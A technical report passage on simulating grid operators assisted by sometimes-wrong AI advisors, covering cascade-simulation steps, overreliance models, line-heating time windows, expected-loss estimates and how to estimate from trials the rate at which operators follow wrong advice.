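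Getting independent data requires separate instruments. AEP had its own at its end of the shared line, which is why it saw the trip that FirstEnergy missed. A cheaper step is to make data failures visible, for example by showing when each reading last changed and sounding a warning if the alarm system stops. Software such as PRO-AID can also check for readings that contradict each other, but it may not detect false readings that agree.

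A different model can also be worse. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families only slightly lowered the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell. Taking a vote among many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

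A phone call to the neighbouring control room takes little effort, but if both rooms have the same wrong advice and both operators believe it, the call will only make them more confident. In the example, that happens in 1.8% of events. In another 2.4%, only one operator believes the advice, and a call could help. Suppose the operator who is right convinces the other in half of these calls but gives way in a quarter, as AEP did when it dismissed its own evidence. Each room's failure rate would fall from 3% to 2.7%, but the chance that both fail would rise from 1.8% to 2.4%.

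Calls between control rooms are more likely to reveal errors if the rooms use different AI advisors, because two wrong advisors may then disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared pairs of models on two sets of exam questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other. If two advisors gave different wrong diagnoses, operators who compared them would know that at least one was wrong.

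The most useful call comes from somebody who has their own instruments and doesn't use the advisor. Suppose such a person called both control rooms, and each call had a 50% chance of changing the mind of an operator who would have followed the wrong advice. Each operator's chance of following it would fall from 60% to 30%, and both would fail in 5% × 30% × 30% = 0.45% of events, even with identical advisors and data. Operators who haven't practised may change their minds less often than that. FirstEnergy's operators had never trained for an emergency in a simulator, and they dismissed two calls from AEP that were correct.

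## Building an assisted operator into a cascade simulation

Most cascade simulations already calculate which lines are overloaded, and many also calculate when each one will trip. To add an advisor that is sometimes wrong, a modeller has to simulate the advice, the operator's reaction and the effect of the resulting action, with all three on the same clock as the grid.

### The algorithm step by step

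These steps follow one event from the first fault to the end of the cascade. A Monte Carlo program repeats them thousands of times and averages the losses.

1. Draw the event and look up its class. The event might be the loss of two lines in a storm. Its class sets the advisor's error rate, and the operator's typical delay and error rate, for faults of that kind.
2. Generate the sensor data. Start from the true state of the grid, then add noise, out-of-date values and failed sensors. If the advisor and the operator use the same data feed, a single random draw should determine whether it fails for both.
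3. Produce the advice. Draw how long the advisor takes, then whether its answer is right, wrong or missing. Wrong advice should name a specific action, so that the program can work out what that action does.
4. Let the operator accept, check or ignore the advice. Accepting takes only as long as reading it. Checking takes longer and reveals some of the errors. An operator who ignores the advice has the delay and error rate of someone without an advisor.
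5. Apply the action, if there is one. The right action removes the overload, and a wrong one changes the grid in some other way. If the operator does nothing, the lines keep heating.
6. Run the network on to the next change, such as a line tripping or an action taking effect. Recalculate the power flows and the time each overloaded line has left.
7. Allow for later discovery. If the overload is still there after a while, the operator may realise that the action was wrong and try again with less time.
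8. Update the operator's reliance on the advisor, then draw the next event.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat until no line is overloaded or the cascade becomes too fast for people to affect. *Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade* (Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau, 2014) describes a slow first phase, in which lines heat up much more slowly than electrical effects develop. *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena* (Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen) also divides blackouts into slow and fast stages, and notes that the operator's role depends on the speed. Once the fast stage begins, the program should leave the response to automatic protection.

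Some cascades have almost no slow stage. Wang and colleagues describe the blackout of 8 September 2011 in the south-western United States, which took 11 minutes and left about seven million people without power. If operators had a median delay of 20 minutes, with the spread used in earlier examples (σ = 0.8), 77% of them would take longer than 11 minutes. If an advisor halved the median, 45% would still be too late.

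Step 2 requires the program to keep the true state of the grid separate from the estimates of it that people and software use. Stamber and colleagues do this in their simulation of restarting a blacked-out grid. Their "ground truth" simulator models the grid itself and can depart from the assumptions behind the restoration plan, so their simulated operator has to cope with any differences.

For step 5, a modeller can build on two papers from the Université libre de Bruxelles. Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024) combined a method for estimating human error with a program that finds the best corrective action. They compared the risk of lost supply on two test grids with no manual actions, with perfect manual actions and with imperfect ones. In a follow-up, Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) separated failures of diagnosis from failures of action and allowed for a wider range of consequences.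 That separation is useful because an advisor may improve the operator's diagnosis without improving how well they carry out the action.

### Choosing whether to check, and learning from mistakes

The simplest way to program step 4 is to give each choice a fixed probability. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses a more flexible rule. Simulated users can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Each option has a utility, which is roughly the score the user expects minus the effort, and the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(θ × utility). With a larger θ, users choose the option with the highest utility more reliably.

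Suppose θ is 10, and the utilities are 0.75 for accepting, 0.70 for checking and 0.55 for working alone. The operator then accepts the advice 57% of the time, checks it 35% of the time and works alone 8% of the time. If more alarms come in and lower the utility of checking to 0.60, the operator checks only 16% of the time. The modeller can therefore use this rule to represent the effect of pressure on checking without setting a separate probability for every level of workload.

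Later discovery in step 7 matters much more when there is plenty of time. Suppose that half of the operators who follow wrong advice notice after 15 minutes that the lines are still heating, and start again without the advisor, with a median delay of 20 minutes. With a 30-minute window, they have 15 minutes left and 64% of them are too late, so 82% of all the operators who followed the wrong advice fail. With a two-hour window, only about 2% of those who start again are too late, and the overall failure rate falls to 51%. The lines keep heating during the failed attempt, so the program must not reset their temperatures when the operator starts again.

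Step 8 should use what the operator saw, which may differ from what really happened. In Biswas's model, people learn whether an answer is right only by checking it. If they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker and overly optimistic impression of the AI's quality. Grid operators get more feedback, since a useless action leaves the overload in place. But if demand falls just after they follow wrong advice, the overload disappears and the advice seems to have been right.

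Reliance may also fall too far after a bad experience. *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026) modelled how dispatchers' memories of past outcomes affect their decisions in simulated subway floods. It warns that operators may overcorrect after a failure and recommends training them for the psychological aftermath, though the findings still need testing with professionals. A modeller could represent this by making a discovered error lower reliance more than a success raises it.

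Simulations covering several years might also let the operator's unaided skill change. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates people whose skill grows or declines depending on how they use AI. The paper describes its rules as deliberately stylised and does not claim to reproduce how people learn, so a modeller should compare runs with and without changing skill.

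### System dynamics and agent-based versions

The algorithm above suits an agent-based model, in which operators can differ in how fast they work and how much they trust the advisor. *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids*, for example, makes the error probability depend partly on training and experience. Agents can also share an advisor or a data feed, so the model can represent errors that affect several control rooms at once.

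A system dynamics version replaces individual events with stocks and average flows. Overloads fill one stock, and operators' actions drain it. Modelling wrong advice requires a second stock, for overloads that operators mistakenly believe they have fixed. If 3% of overloads get a wrong remedy, 3% of the outflow from the first stock goes into the second, which drains back into the first as operators discover their mistakes. A third stock can represent average reliance on the advisor.

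This version runs quickly and works well for slow changes, such as reliance growing over several months, but it handles deadlines badly. If the median delay is 20 minutes and σ is 0.8, the mean delay is 27.5 minutes. A model that gives every response this mean delay never misses a 30-minute window, although real operators with these delays would miss it 31% of the time. An advisor that halved the delay would therefore seem to have no benefit. Drawing a new delay for each run fixes this, but the modeller then has to run the model many times.

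Averaging also replaces rare failures with a small failure in every event. If 3 of 100 events cause a complete blackout, the average is 3% of a blackout per event, and a disturbance that small might never overload the next line.

Averages can even create sudden changes that individuals would not. In Biswas's model, people become more willing to accept AI answers unchecked when they see colleagues doing so. The averaged version of the model is:

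u = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θ(su − c)))

Here u is the share of people who accept answers unchecked, s is the strength of colleagues' influence, and c is the advantage of being careful. If θ is 10, s is 0.6 and c is 0.3, the equation has two stable solutions, with 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked. A small disturbance could tip a group from one to the other. In the agent-based version, the share of people who verified answers fell from 29% to 0.2% as s rose from 0 to 0.6. The decline was smooth, probably because people differed from one another. If checking suddenly collapses in a system dynamics model, the modeller should test whether it also does so in an agent-based version.

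### How line heating sets the time window

The 30-minute window in these examples is an assumption, but a simulation can calculate the window from the physics of the line. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, by Anghel, Werley and Motter, does this with a simple heating equation. Current heats the line and the surrounding air cools it. If the load stays the same, the line approaches a steady temperature, and the difference between this temperature and that of the air is proportional to the square of the power. An overloaded line has a steady temperature above its limit, so it will eventually trip, after a time of:

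window = τ × ln( (E − S) ÷ (E − C) )

E is the line's steady temperature at the new load, S is its temperature when the overload begins, and C is the critical temperature at which the line trips. The time constant, τ, measures how slowly the line heats up. The equation above corrects the published version, which has the fraction upside down and would give a negative time.

The table shows the window for a line with a time constant of 50 minutes that carried a steady 80% of its rating before the fault. It also gives the chance, from the lognormal formula, that the operator is too late, for median delays of 20 minutes without an advisor and 10 minutes with one.

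| New load, as a share of the rating | Time window | Too late, no advisor | Too late, with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108% | 58 minutes | 9% | 1.4% |
| 120% | 30 minutes | 31% | 8.5% |
| 150% | 12.7 minutes | 72% | 38% |
| 170% | 8.7 minutes | 85% | 57% |

Weather also changes how long the operator has to act. In this model, doubling the wind speed lets a line carry about 19% more power before it overheats, so a line loaded to 120% of its original limit would be only about 1% over the new one. An advisor that uses yesterday's wind forecast could therefore badly misjudge the time left even if it diagnoses the problem correctly.

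When a line is overloaded, the simulated operator in Anghel and colleagues' model responds in one of three ways. With probability p₁, the operator disconnects the line before it suffers damage. With probability p₂, the operator misjudges the state of the line and does nothing, so the line heats up until it trips. With probability p₃, the operator adjusts the generators and cuts off some customers to relieve the overload. The three probabilities add up to 1.

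The model therefore already has a parameter that can represent an advisor's effects. The probability p₂ covers overloads the operator misses, either because the grid's monitoring software has failed or because the operator underestimates the danger. It is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on how fast the line is heating or on what anyone has advised. A modeller can replace it with a probability that accounts for late responses and wrong advice.

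The program keeps a chronological list of future events, including random failures, repairs and line trips from overheating. If something else happens before an overloaded line trips, the program updates the line's temperature, recalculates the flows and works out a new trip time. This works well for step 6 because an operator can act a minute before the line trips or a minute after.

### An outage that costs 974 MW or 108 MW

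Anghel and colleagues tested the model on a grid with 100 nodes, 133 lines and 24 generators, which supplies local customers with about 2,000 MW. They removed four high-voltage lines connecting the largest generators in the north to the south-east, which has customers but no generators. This left two lines at about 120% of their rating and two at about 108%.

If the operator does nothing, the two most heavily loaded lines disconnect after 3.6 hours. Their power moves to other lines, raising two of them to about 170% and 150% of their ratings, and these disconnect at 3.8 and 4.2 hours. The only remaining path to the south-east is overloaded, and when it disconnects at 4.23 hours, customers lose 974 MW. The blackout lasts until hour 25.5, when the first of the original four lines is repaired.

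If the operator instead cuts off some customers immediately, 108 MW is enough to remove all the overloads. Adjusting the generators at the same time reduces the cut needed to 73 MW. These smaller cuts last slightly longer, about 25 hours compared with 21, but they still prevent most of the energy loss. Customers lose about 20,700 MWh if the operator does nothing, compared with 2,700 MWh if the operator promptly cuts 108 MW.

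An advisor could hardly improve the operator's timing in this case, because with 3.6 hours available and a median delay of 20 minutes, an unassisted operator would be late only about 0.15% of the time. The next example keeps the losses but shortens the window to 30 minutes to show what an advisor does when time is short. North American rules allow grid operators to exceed the limits that protect the wider network for at most 30 minutes, according to *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) by FERC, the US energy regulator. A line may trip sooner or later than this legal limit.

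### Four estimates of the expected loss

Suppose that an operator who takes the right action within 30 minutes loses 108 MW, and one who acts too late loses 974 MW. Wrong advice that the operator follows ends in the same way as doing nothing. The expected loss is then:

Expected loss = 108 MW + 866 MW × P(failure)

The 866 MW is the difference between the two outcomes. The probability of failure combines wrong advice and lateness:

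P(failure) = wf + (1 − wf) × P(too late)

Here w is the chance that the advice is wrong and f is the chance that the operator follows wrong advice. As before, the advisor cuts the median delay from 20 minutes to 10, σ is 0.8, and f is 60%, the rate assumed for operators under pressure.

| Model | P(failure) | Expected loss | Expected loss if diagnosis took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 30.6% | 373 MW | – |
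| Delay-only model | 8.5% | 182 MW | 108 MW |
| Advice wrong in 5% of events | 11.2% | 205 MW | 134 MW |
| Hard events, advice wrong in 25% | 22.2% | 300 MW | 238 MW |

The delay-only model predicts that the advisor will save 191 MW per event on average. If the advice is wrong in 5% of events, the saving is 168 MW, so the delay-only model overestimates the saving only slightly. In hard events, where the advice is wrong a quarter of the time, the saving is only 73 MW. The 73 MW figure assumes that the operator's delays are no longer in hard events than in others, but in practice they probably would be.

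The last column shows why faster diagnosis can't solve the whole problem. If the operator took no time at all, the delay-only model's loss would fall to the unavoidable 108 MW. But operators would still follow wrong advice in 3% of all events, or 15% of hard ones, which adds 26 MW to the expected loss in the third row and 130 MW in the fourth.

The best way to improve the advisor therefore depends on the event class. When the advice is wrong in 5% of events, halving the median delay again, to five minutes, lowers the loss from 205 to 145 MW, while halving the advisor's error rate lowers it only to 193 MW. In hard events the two improvements help about equally, with the shorter delay lowering the loss from 300 to 247 MW and the lower error rate lowering it to 241 MW.

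Separate classes also matter when the mix of events changes. If the advisor is wrong in 5% of events, all of them among the 20% that are hard, the expected loss is still 205 MW. If a storm made half of the events hard, the loss would rise to 241 MW.

Advice can also improve the actions operators take, which a delay-only model leaves out. Suppose the advisor shows operators how to adjust the generators, so that a timely response limits the loss to 73 MW instead of 108 MW. With the 5% error rate, the expected loss would then be 174 MW, compared with 182 MW in the delay-only model. A model of the advice should therefore allow it to make operators' actions better as well as worse.

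Wrong advice can do more harm than inaction or simply cause unnecessary losses, so treating it as equivalent to inaction is a convenient simplification. Anghel and colleagues simulated an operator who always responds but may act too early or too late as an overload grows. When the operator kept every line at or below 100% of its rating, the average loss over the whole simulation was 0.35 MW. Keeping lines below 95% raised the average loss to 10.9 MW, about 30 times as much, because the operator made unnecessary cuts. Tolerating loads up to 110% resulted in an average loss of 1.8 MW. These results come from one grid and one set of assumptions, but they show that overly cautious advice can increase losses even if the operator never misses an alarm.

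### Estimating the numbers from trials

Simulator sessions can supply the delays, and tests of the advisor alone can supply w, but estimating f requires trials with wrong advice.

Even if no operator follows wrong advice during an experiment, f may be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for this situation. If an event has not occurred in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. If operators receive wrong advice in 60 trials and never follow it, f could still be as high as about 5%.

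The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is better for small trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that exact limits are not difficult to compute, though the simple rule is very accurate when n is large. The table uses the exact limit and shows how much loss could remain hidden in the 30-minute example.

| Wrong-advice trials, none followed | Upper limit for f | Added loss, advice wrong in 5% of events | Added loss, advice wrong in 25% |
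|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Up to 18 MW | Up to 89 MW |
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 4 MW | Up to 19 MW |
| 100 | 3.0% | Up to 1 MW | Up to 6 MW |

Only trials with wrong advice count towards n. If an advisor is wrong 5% of the time, a test with 100 ordinary faults will include about five wrong diagnoses, so even a perfect result belongs in the first row. The modeller could instead use all 100 faults to estimate the chance of a joint failure directly. If no joint failure occurred, the upper limit would be about 3% of events, the same as the rate in the example where the advice is wrong 5% of the time and operators follow it 60% of the time. The test therefore couldn't rule out that example.

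The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so 30 trials with three operators are less informative than 30 trials with 30 operators. A limit based on trials with easy faults also doesn't apply to hard ones.

The modeller can get a central estimate by combining the trial with earlier evidence. If earlier experiments suggest that f is about 25%, but involved different people and tasks, the modeller might give them the same weight as eight trials in which operators followed the wrong advice twice. Adding 30 new trials in which nobody followed it gives two out of 38, or about 5%. The weight of eight is a judgement, so trying other weights is worthwhile. Setting f to zero would be a mistake whatever the weight, because the simulation could then never produce a joint failure of this kind.

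Before using the program, the modeller should also check it against cases with known answers. With w set to zero, it should match the delay-only result of 182 MW. With the original window of 3.6 hours and no advisor, it should give a loss of about 109 MW.

### A test for the delay-only model

A delay-only model is good enough if adding wrong advice would hardly change the benefit it predicts. The share of the benefit that wrong advice cancels is:

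Share cancelled = w × f × (L_wrong − L_delay) ÷ (L_none − L_delay)

L_none is the expected loss without an advisor, L_delay is the loss in the delay-only model, and L_wrong is the loss when the operator follows wrong advice. The modeller should calculate the share for each event class, with w and f at the top of their plausible ranges. If the share is below about 10%, the delay-only model is probably adequate, although the right cut-off depends on the decision. If it is above 100%, the delay-only model predicts a benefit even though the advisor increases the loss.

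| Event class | Advice wrong (w) | Wrong advice followed (f) | Share of benefit cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute window, ordinary events | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 30-minute window, ordinary events | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| 30-minute window, hard events | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| 30-minute window, hard events | 25% | 60% | 62% |
| Two-hour window, ordinary events | 5% | 60% | 258% |

Only the first row passes. The last row fails by the widest margin because operators with two hours are rarely late even without assistance. A faster diagnosis can reduce their expected loss only from 119 MW to 109 MW, but the wrong advice raises it to 135 MW.

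The result also depends on how much damage a wrong action can do. If following wrong advice blacked out the whole grid, a loss of 2,000 MW, the share cancelled in the second row would rise from 12% to 29%.

A class can pass this test and still need a fuller model. The test compares average losses at one site, so it leaves out errors shared between sites, and it assumes that f stays the same throughout the simulation.

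### The objection that more parameters mean false precision

Critics can reasonably object that modellers who don't know f shouldn't put it in a formula. An expected loss of 205 MW looks more scientific than it is when one of the inputs is a guess. The full algorithm makes this worse because it also needs checking times, discovery rates and a rule for updating reliance, most of which nobody has measured in a control room.

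But a delay-only model implicitly sets the chance that operators follow wrong advice to exactly zero. This assumption is harder to see because the formula omits the number, yet it is more precise than any range, and the experiments contradict it.

The better response to uncertainty is to report a range. Suppose the advisor is wrong in 2% to 10% of events and operators follow wrong advice 10% to 40% of the time. With the 30-minute window, the expected loss is between 183 and 213 MW, well below the 373 MW without an advisor, so the modeller can conclude that the advisor helps without knowing either rate accurately. With the two-hour window, the loss is between 111 and 143 MW, compared with 119 MW without an advisor. The advisor might then help or do harm, and somebody should measure f before relying on the advisor.

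The critics are right that a modeller shouldn't add every possible detail. For the average loss in this example, the eight steps reduce to the delay and the product of w and f, so a first version of the program needs only those. Checking times and changing reliance are worth adding only if they could affect the decision. Kamyab and colleagues similarly test how sensitive their results are to the operator's basic failure probability.

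Wrong advice isn't always the most important uncertainty. An experiment with about 20 people might only show that σ is between 0.6 and 1.2. With the 30-minute window, that range puts the delay-only model's expected loss between 137 and 264 MW, a much wider spread than the 183 to 213 MW from uncertainty about the advice. A modeller with money for one more experiment on faults like these should probably spend it on measuring delays. With the two-hour window, the same uncertainty about σ changes the delay-only result only from 108 to 125 MW, and trials with wrong advice would be a better use of the money.
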